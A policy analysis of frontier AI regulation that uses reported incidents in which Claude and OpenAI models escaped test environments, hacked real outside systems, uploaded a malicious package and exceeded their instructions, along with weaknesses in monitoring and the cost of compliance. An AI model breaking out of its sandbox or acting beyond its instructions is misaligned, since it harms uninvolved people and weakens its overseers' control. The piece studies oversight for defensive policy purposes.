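Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), gives a different cause from OpenAI's. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

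Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

KQED describes a warning from April, when a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, built a route to the wider internet. The test worked as intended because it revealed a dangerous capability to the people looking for it. The later incidents involved the same kind of skill but exposed outsiders to the risk.

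OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments by finding unknown flaws, while Anthropic's models got out because the people in charge made a mistake. Rules for these environments would therefore have to require both strong barriers and checks on the set-up.

### Harm that a release gate can't prevent

The model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack would never have reached a release gate. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a version of GPT-5.6, which the White House had just cleared for general release. That release came on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. The reviewers may have been right about the product, since OpenAI reduced its safeguards for the test but not for customers. But their decision did not protect against what OpenAI did with the same model in its own laboratory.

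A release gate could even make such accidents more likely. To satisfy a demanding official, a developer has to find out the most its model can do, which means running more tests with the safeguards off. A legislature that requires these tests should also set rules for running them safely.

Testing how well a model can hack requires removing the safeguards that make it refuse. Monitoring the model's reasoning and being ready to stop the test don't make it less capable, so OpenAI could have kept both safeguards in place in July and still measured what it wanted to measure.

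A reporting duty that began in training might also have helped. If California's 15-day deadline had covered any unauthorised internet access by a frontier model, OpenAI would have had until about mid-June, some four weeks before the attack, to report what its staff saw in late May. Even if state officials had understood the report no better than OpenAI's managers understood the signs, somebody at the company would have had to write it, so the people who restarted the tests in July would have been more likely to know about the message board.

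### The burden on research

Earlier control would slow a lot of harmless research. OpenAI says its response to the attack caused significant cost and delays. Developers constantly start new training runs and tests, so a 30-day wait before each one, as in drug trials, would be unworkable.

Regulators would do better to approve the laboratory than each experiment. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections, but they need specific permission for only a few kinds of experiment. A developer could similarly show an inspector how it isolates its models, who receives alerts and who can stop a run. It would then be free to experiment within those limits.

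The rules could also apply only to models above a certain level of hacking skill. OpenAI already uses such a threshold for its own monitoring, set at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer may misjudge whether a partly trained model is above the threshold, so it would need to repeat short capability tests during training.

Enforcement is harder because an experiment is less visible to a regulator than a product launch, and in July the developer itself didn't notice for more than a week. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If those systems miss an escape, the developer won't know to report it.

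An inspector can still check, before anything goes wrong, whether the monitors are running. This is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, and it would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's tests. Victims provide another check, as Hugging Face did in July, because a regulator can compare their reports with the developer's. A developer determined to hide an experiment might still succeed, especially if nobody outside the company was harmed, so early duties will probably catch carelessness more often than concealment.

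### When a duty should lapse

Someone can still steal a model's weights after the developer withdraws it from sale. After the attack, OpenAI encrypted its research model and restricted access to it, but did not say it had deleted the model. The duties to protect the weights and report a theft should therefore last as long as the developer keeps a copy. The duty to report misuse can end once a hosted model is offline and the developer has finished checking its records. If the weights are public, this duty has no natural end.

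A ban or limit on release needs a review date. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon match the capabilities behind the July attack. Once attackers can get the same capabilities elsewhere, restricting one company's model mainly deprives defenders of it. A regulator could review each restriction every three months and lift it unless the model would still give attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Any modification that made the model much more capable would restart the testing duties.

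## Checking what developers report

A regulator usually can't tell from a developer's report alone whether the developer has left something out. Drug companies are a good test case because they face both an approval gate and disclosure duties. They send the FDA their evidence on a new drug, and other laws require them to inform investors and publish the results of many trials. Researchers have compared what companies told the agency with what they told everyone else.

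### What the FDA knew and the public didn't

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems. Until 2025 the agency generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so the public had to rely on the company's account. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compares 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases.

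The companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and their releases about another 13 repeated none of the FDA's points. They disclosed 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14%. In seven letters the FDA reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one company mentioned this. Companies were more open about requests for a new clinical trial, disclosing 19 of 32, perhaps because investors would soon have noticed the delay.

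The FDA sometimes refuses to review an application because it is too incomplete. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the FDA's reasons.

Doctors were also poorly informed about drugs that the FDA had approved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 trials successful, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look successful. A doctor who read every journal would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful.

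The antidepressants worked, but the journals overstated their average effect by about a third. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of the wider literature, found selective reporting on treatments for 40 medical conditions.

Turner and colleagues could measure the distortion only because companies had to give the FDA their trial plans and results before selling the drugs. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* later examined 105 antidepressant trials and found ten failed trials that had been published as successes, because the articles left out unfavorable outcomes or changed which outcome was the main one. Nobody could have detected these changes without the FDA's reviews.

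Even the FDA's public files were incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* requested the agency's reviews of six antidepressants, and the response omitted the average results of nine unsuccessful trials.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on four newer antidepressants, found that journals had openly reported seven of 15 unsuccessful trials, a much larger share than before. This may be partly because a 2007 law requires companies and universities to post the results of many trials on a public website, usually within a year.

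But compliance with that law has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. The organisations responsible had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% when late reports were included. Companies did better than universities. The FDA could fine late reporters more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* dates the power to impose these fines to a 2016 rule.

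Compliance with voluntary standards was even lower. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 1.6% of the universities' trials met the World Health Organization's best practices for reporting, most of which were not legally required. The two studies cover different organisations and standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, drug companies send trial results to the FDA because they want its approval, whereas ignoring an unenforced duty to inform the public has few consequences.

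An approval gate can therefore give officials good evidence and leave everyone else with only the company's version. To close this gap, the FDA posted more than 200 refusal letters in July 2025, beginning a policy it calls "radical transparency." Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most of the letters were already public because they concerned drugs the agency had later approved.

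The more important change came that September, when the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. The agency names the companies but redacts trade secrets, sometimes removing large parts of a letter, as BioPharma Dive found with some of the July batch. A lawyer told RAPS, a publication for regulatory specialists, that prompt release might violate the agency's own disclosure rules. A legislature that wants to know why officials held back a frontier model should therefore write the duty to publish into law rather than rely on the goodwill of whoever runs the agency.

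### Who finds out what a company hides

The FDA can compare a company's public statements with its application, but most regulators have no second account to compare. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies became public between 1996 and 2004. The table covers the cases that someone other than the company's management revealed.

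| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with a formal duty to look for accounting fraud, together exposed as many cases as employees did. Employees learn of fraud through their ordinary work, while an auditor has to find it in records that the company provides. But in 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who exposed the fraud, that person reported being fired, being pushed out or having their job significantly changed.

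Financial rewards made a large difference to how often employees exposed fraud. A federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable.

Many corporate frauds never become public. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third are detected in normal times. They studied companies that had to find new auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. The new auditors, journalists and investors examined these companies with unusual suspicion, and the estimate is based on the extra frauds that came to light. If even this scrutiny missed some, the share detected in normal times is lower still. If hidden dangerous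 capabilities were also detected only a third of the time, then to deter a developer from hiding one, the fine would have to be more than three times what the developer gains by hiding it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why auditors may find so little. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. At about half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

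Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat measurements.

Developers hire their own auditors under two of the main audit schemes for frontier models, the White House's voluntary commitments and Illinois's SB 315. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat. A state could instead charge developers a fee, choose the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult, because only a few organisations can do this work and several already have agreements with the developers. Two good teams may also honestly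 disagree about what a frontier model can do, since there is no standard instrument for measuring it as there is for checking a chimney.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has tested whether an outsider can usefully check a developer's own account. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was unlikely. The argument relies on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

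Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion that depends on weak models will stop holding as the models improve, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the change.

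The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Their view still changed, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

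According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its own report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered the contractors' conversations for 11 months. Most early coverage led with the new rating for misalignment risk instead. A developer can therefore disclose a serious failure and still have few people notice.

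METR's next project, from 12 August to 29 October, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and conversations with staff. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

METR found that the private version of Anthropic's August report expressed more uncertainty than the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its best estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than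 two".

The distinction mattered because Anthropic's threshold was a twofold acceleration of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

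METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, and other assumptions that mostly fitted the data about equally well gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The team attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but this was a judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the cause.

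Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as necessary.

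His reason may be sound, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement in a field where experts don't agree on how to measure the risk. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had warned about this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An AI evaluator who declares a risk low is offering an opinion, without the shared rules that an accountant applies when signing off a company's books, so other researchers need the evidence to judge that opinion.

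Even if publishing the evidence would speed up Anthropic's competitors, the company could show it to a regulator and a second evaluator, both bound to keep it secret. They would then say publicly whether they agreed with METR.

METR's reviews also led Anthropic to check its own records more thoroughly. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, along with an updated review that accounted for planned changes to the report. In August, gathering test records for METR led Anthropic to discover a set that its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. These records contained the fourth of the Claude break-ins. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

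### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to make the company accountable for decisions when it can't publish all the evidence behind them. OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

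| Arrangement | Access | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment at Anthropic | The internal version of one risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Unpublished data and staff interviews; Anthropic could refuse requests | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the best evidence |
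| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions; no veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | A scope agreed with each organisation | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

How broadly a contract defines confidential information matters at least as much as whether it lets the developer veto a report. Anthropic held a veto in October and the public lost nothing, but in November it removed most of the important evidence by redaction alone. If the developer decides what is confidential, even a "narrow" right to redact can grow. A regulator or another outsider with access to the full text could settle disputes.

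OpenAI's right to request delays could also matter a great deal, since a warning about a frontier model is much less useful once the model is on sale. Its agreements involve several organisations, which may notice different problems, but when each has a limited scope, all of them can miss a danger. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

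Even short visits have uncovered flaws in developers' safeguards. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring and also found several weaknesses. In both cases the evaluators tested whether the safeguards worked, which they could not have done by reading the companies' reports.

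People disagree about whether METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because its staff have close social ties to the company, it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to step aside.

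METR is more financially independent than an ordinary accountant. It says it has never taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments, so it doesn't need a developer's fees to survive. METR has largely avoided the conflict of interest in Gujarat, where the factories paid their auditors.

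The ties are harder to remove, because few people understand frontier models well and many of those who do have worked together. Anthropic compares the METR team to examiners who work inside banks. American bank regulators regularly rotate those examiners, and senior ones must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. METR's team could adopt similar rules.

Gyges's strongest point is that AI developers, unlike banks, can dismiss their examiners. The companies had the right to withdraw from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators who rely on voluntary access are therefore most likely to lose it when they are about to report something damaging.

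Giving evaluators more access also makes them a target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. It found no sign that they had obtained anything sensitive, but called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that holds a developer's unreleased research needs to protect it about as well as the developer does.

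### Government testers

A government can give its testers secure buildings, classified information and steady funding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also shown that a government tester can publish unfavourable findings about a leading developer's model. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test and had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own analysis on 23 October, alongside a further report from the institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

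The institute was therefore disclosing a problem in its own laboratory as well as in the model. It has since stopped connecting such tests to the internet by default. Any rule about reporting escapes from tests should cover both evaluators and developers.

AISI has tested models by agreement with their developers, so it shares METR's weakness. It also funds and partners with METR, so a finding the two share isn't quite independently confirmed. The European Commission has more power. Since August, the AI Act has allowed it to demand information about general-purpose models and access to them, evaluate them itself, and fine developers that refuse. METR has a contract to help the Commission's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of a model. This arrangement makes sense because METR knows what to look for and the office can compel developers to provide access.

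In the United States, the federal testing centre has neither the power to compel developers nor a secure distance from the White House.

### Employees who speak up

If frontier AI resembles other industries, employees will expose more concealment than official auditors will. Employees know which tests the company abandoned, which warnings managers ignored and whether a published report matches the internal one. One team at OpenAI, for instance, saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

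SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they work on the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to certain people, such as the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The act doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an engineer who tells an embedded METR researcher that a safety report is misleading might have no protection under it, though other laws could help. Adding evaluators to the list would be easy and would make embedded evaluators more useful, because someone who works in the building every day is easier to approach than a state official.

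The act also offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar scheme under the act would need much larger fines to work, since 30% of the current $1 million maximum is $300,000, and an experienced researcher at a frontier developer may hold stock worth many times that. Because large rewards can attract weak or dishonest claims, the state should pay only when a report leads to a successful case.

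If a developer never runs a test, its staff have no result to leak, but they can still report that nobody ran it. That report is useful to a regulator if the law requires testing.

### A checklist for judging an evaluator

Anthropic says its evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company. These conditions are sensible, but a government that relies on an evaluator's findings should ask for more. If it suspects the results are bad, it should care most about the power to compel disclosure. Expertise matters most when the developer is cooperative but may have missed something.

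| Quality | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the evaluator choose what to examine, including unreleased models and original records? | The developer picks the documents |
| Expertise | Has the evaluator found faults that the developer's staff missed, or that someone planted as a check? | It has only reviewed reports |
| Pay | Who chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to rehire it? | The developer does all three |
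| Freedom to publish | Who decides what to redact, and will readers know what is missing? | The developer alone decides what is confidential |
| Power to compel | What happens if the developer refuses a request or ends the arrangement? | The evaluator can only leave |

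## Estimating the cost of compliance and delay

Outside evaluators, repeat tests and waiting periods all make a regime more expensive. The expense has four parts, and different people bear each one.

| Cost | Who pays first | Who else gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and audit | The developer | Its customers lose if it raises prices |
| Required testing | The developer, or the state if officials run the tests | Research projects lose staff and computing time |
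| Delay | The developer, in lost sales | Customers wait, including those who would use the model to repair software |
| Lost entry and competition | Companies that never start, or give up | Customers have less choice; established companies gain |

Audit costs are the easiest to measure because auditors invoice for their work. Estimates of delay and of how many companies the rule kept out of the market depend on a guess about what companies would have done without it.

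### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 makes the managers of a listed company assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent theft and false accounts. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to check the assessment. Illinois's audits of frontier developers will work similarly.

Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), so *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below that threshold. Compliance raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for a company worth $135 million, according to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies. Iliev concluded that the act had, on balance, reduced the market value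 of small companies.

Some of the cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was a start-up cost. Coates and Srinivasan cite an estimate that the 1,000 largest American companies spent an average of $5.9 million each in the first year, and surveys that put the second year 15% to 40% lower. Costs fell by roughly another quarter after 2007, when the audit regulator let auditors concentrate on the main risks. A first-year estimate for a frontier AI law would probably also overstate the cost in later years.

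Small companies may have had less relief. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting researchers, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, studied companies near the $75 million line from 2004 to 2015. Those that had to hire an auditor for the extra check paid 50% more in audit fees than exempt companies and had 25% higher overheads. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then widened again after regulators began examining this part of auditors' work more closely. The researchers found no sign that the extra check had made the accounts more reliable.

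The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found a smaller effect in recent years. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies, which may not be typical, and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. It also cites a survey in which companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, while those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Compliance therefore takes a much larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

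Section 404 is only one of the rules that listed companies face. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) infers how much companies would pay to avoid a rule from how many stay just below the size at which it applies. It estimates that various disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. Yet changes in these costs explain only 7.4% of the fall in new share offerings since 2000, according to UVA Darden, a business school, which suggests that rules can be expensive for the companies they cover without keeping many others from listing.

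### Confidential filing and the JOBS Act

In 2012 Congress passed the JOBS Act, which relaxed the rules on going public for companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. For example, they could submit two years of audited accounts instead of three. They could also send the SEC a confidential draft and sound out large investors before publishing anything.

Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO volume*, estimate that the act led to 21 more initial public offerings a year, an increase of 25%. They attribute this more to the option to file confidentially than to reduced paperwork. A public filing reveals a company's plans to competitors, and one in five companies that filed publicly from 1985 to 2000 later withdrew the offering. About 90% of eligible companies chose to file confidentially, while at most 53% used any one of the provisions that reduced paperwork.

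An AI developer may care more about who reads its report than how long it is. That would be a reason for confidential reporting before release, with a public version afterwards.

But the evidence is weaker than the 25% figure suggests. About three-quarters of the extra offerings came from biotechnology and drug companies. Dambra and colleagues were puzzled to find no effect in technology, the industry closest to AI. *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* found no increase in offerings and no fall in accounting, legal or underwriting fees.

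### The price of a new drug

Drug companies often cite the cost of research to defend their prices, so economists have studied it closely. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives the best-known high estimate. Olivier Wouters and colleagues later reached a lower one, according to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*. Two more recent estimates appear in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) and *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025). All the figures in the table include the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, but they are in different years' dollars.

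| Study | Source of the data | Median per approved drug | Mean per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Confidential figures from 10 large companies | Not given | $2.56 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | Public reports on 63 drugs, mostly from smaller companies | $985 million | $1.34 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Contracts for clinical trials | Not given | $879 million |
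| Mulcahy and colleagues | Research spending of 268 companies, applied to 38 drugs | $708 million | $1.31 billion |

The companies in DiMasi's sample may run more expensive trials, and outsiders can't check their figures. Wouters's sample includes less than a fifth of the drugs approved in the period, because companies rarely publish what they spend on individual drugs, as *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* notes. A few very expensive drugs also raise the averages. When Mulcahy and colleagues excluded two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell by a quarter.

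How an estimate treats failures matters even more. Sertkaya and colleagues put direct spending on a successful drug at $173 million. Including failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and adding the return investors give up while they wait brings the total to $879 million.

The cost of the approval gate is the extra research it requires plus the delay. None of these figures measures that cost, because the studies don't separate the extra research from trials companies would run anyway. The application is relatively cheap. Sertkaya and colleagues put spending during the FDA's review at $2.6 million, and the agency's application fee is now $4.6 million, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

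The wait costs much more. In Sertkaya's data, the review lasted an average of 16 months. If a company has invested $500 million and could earn 11% a year elsewhere, a 16-month wait costs it about $75 million in forgone returns.

Before the fee law of 1992, FDA decisions typically took 21 to 29 months, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports a median of 11.7 months for new drugs approved in 2024. The FDA's ten-month target doesn't include the two months it first takes to accept an application for a new drug. Some companies also have to apply again. Preliminary FDA figures show that the agency approved 68% of standard applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year at the first attempt.

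*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews under the fee law were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, of which companies received $7 billion to $11 billion. The estimated health benefit was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life, compared with at most 56,000 years lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the law and later withdrew.

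They called the 56,000 an extreme upper bound, because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But for the painkiller Vioxx they relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. If Vioxx caused the 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in David Graham's lower estimate, an average loss of 1.6 to 3.5 years of life per case would cancel the whole gain from faster review. This shows how much a cost-benefit study can depend on one bad approval. It doesn't prove that the law did harm, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx under a slower system too.

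### Testing and paperwork for a frontier model

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so researchers don't yet have cost data comparable to the audit fees they used to study Sarbanes-Oxley. A rough estimate of compliance costs has to start from the work the law requires.

Repeating OpenAI's search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. The smallest training run that SB 53 covers uses 10²⁶ operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that run takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million at the same price. Repeating the search would therefore cost about 1% as much as the smallest covered run, and a smaller percentage of the cost of a larger one.

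This estimate of testing costs leaves out salaries, outside evaluators and laboratory studies of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Even if these made testing ten times as expensive, it would still cost only a tenth as much as the smallest covered training run. Only tests that a developer would otherwise have skipped count as a cost of the law.

Paperwork is probably a small cost for the largest developers. If a company needed 20 people to prepare frameworks, system cards and incident reports, and each cost $500,000 a year, it would spend $10 million annually. That is 2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but only 0.05% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Complying with rules in Europe, New York and Illinois would add less to the cost if they accepted the same documents.

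### A 30-day wait in a six-month life

The cost of delay is harder to dismiss than the cost of compliance. Suppose a developer replaces its leading model every six months. The current model earns $10 million a day in profit, and the new one would earn $12 million. The developer can keep selling the old model while it waits, so each day of delay costs it $2 million, not $12 million. This estimate assumes that the next replacement arrives on schedule.

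| Review | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| 30 days, after the developer finishes its own tests | $60 million |
| 30 days, of which 20 overlap with those tests | $20 million |
| 30 days with no overlap, and a rival then takes 10% of the new model's business for five months | $240 million |
| Ten months, the FDA's target for a standard drug | $360 million, all the extra profit from the new model |

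A rival that takes the business gains much of what the developer loses, so the cost to society is well below $240 million. If every developer faces the same wait, fewer customers have reason to switch.

If a model is due to be replaced after six months, a ten-month review would end four months after the planned replacement date. If the replacement also had to wait, the public would always be using models about ten months out of date. A drug company can bear a ten-month wait because it sells its product for much longer. Ten months is about 7% of 12 years of patent-protected sales, whereas even a 30-day review would take up a sixth of the model's six months.

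On 18 November 2026, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. If each had needed a separate 30-day review, officials would have been examining two or three Google models at any time. This pace is manageable only if one approval covers a family of similar models or if minor versions need no approval.

How much the government's review can overlap with the developer's own testing depends on how finished a model must be when the government receives it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible under the voluntary American framework. Reviewing a nearly finished model makes the findings more relevant to the product but leaves less of the developer's testing to run at the same time. A regulator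 could examine an early version first and use the final days to check what had changed.

Nolan also reports that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during its review. This would reduce the danger from internal use, but a developer that relies on its newest model for research could lose more from this restriction than from delayed sales.

Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, warns that reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. But GPT-5.6 reached general release about two weeks after its limited launch. Castro argues more convincingly that American developers would wait while foreign ones kept releasing models. If customers can switch to a foreign model, a national approval gate costs domestic developers more and protects the public less.

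### Whether the rules favour large companies

In August the White House previewed its unpublished framework for a selected group of companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the government to release the text, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Their complaint is fair even though the review is voluntary, because a company that knows the criteria can design its tests around them.

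Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Nolan says their developers avoid the delay, which helps them catch up with the leaders, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Leaving open-weight models out also means the government doesn't examine the Chinese ones it worries about most.

The usual reply to the complaint about large firms is that thresholds exempt small ones. This works fairly well for paperwork. A start-up below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold avoids the most expensive reports, and one that can't afford a $140 million training run avoids the law entirely. But thresholds give companies a reason to stay below them, as Ewens and colleagues found. A developer is unlikely to turn away customers to limit its revenue, but it might well stop training just short of the 10²⁶-operation threshold.

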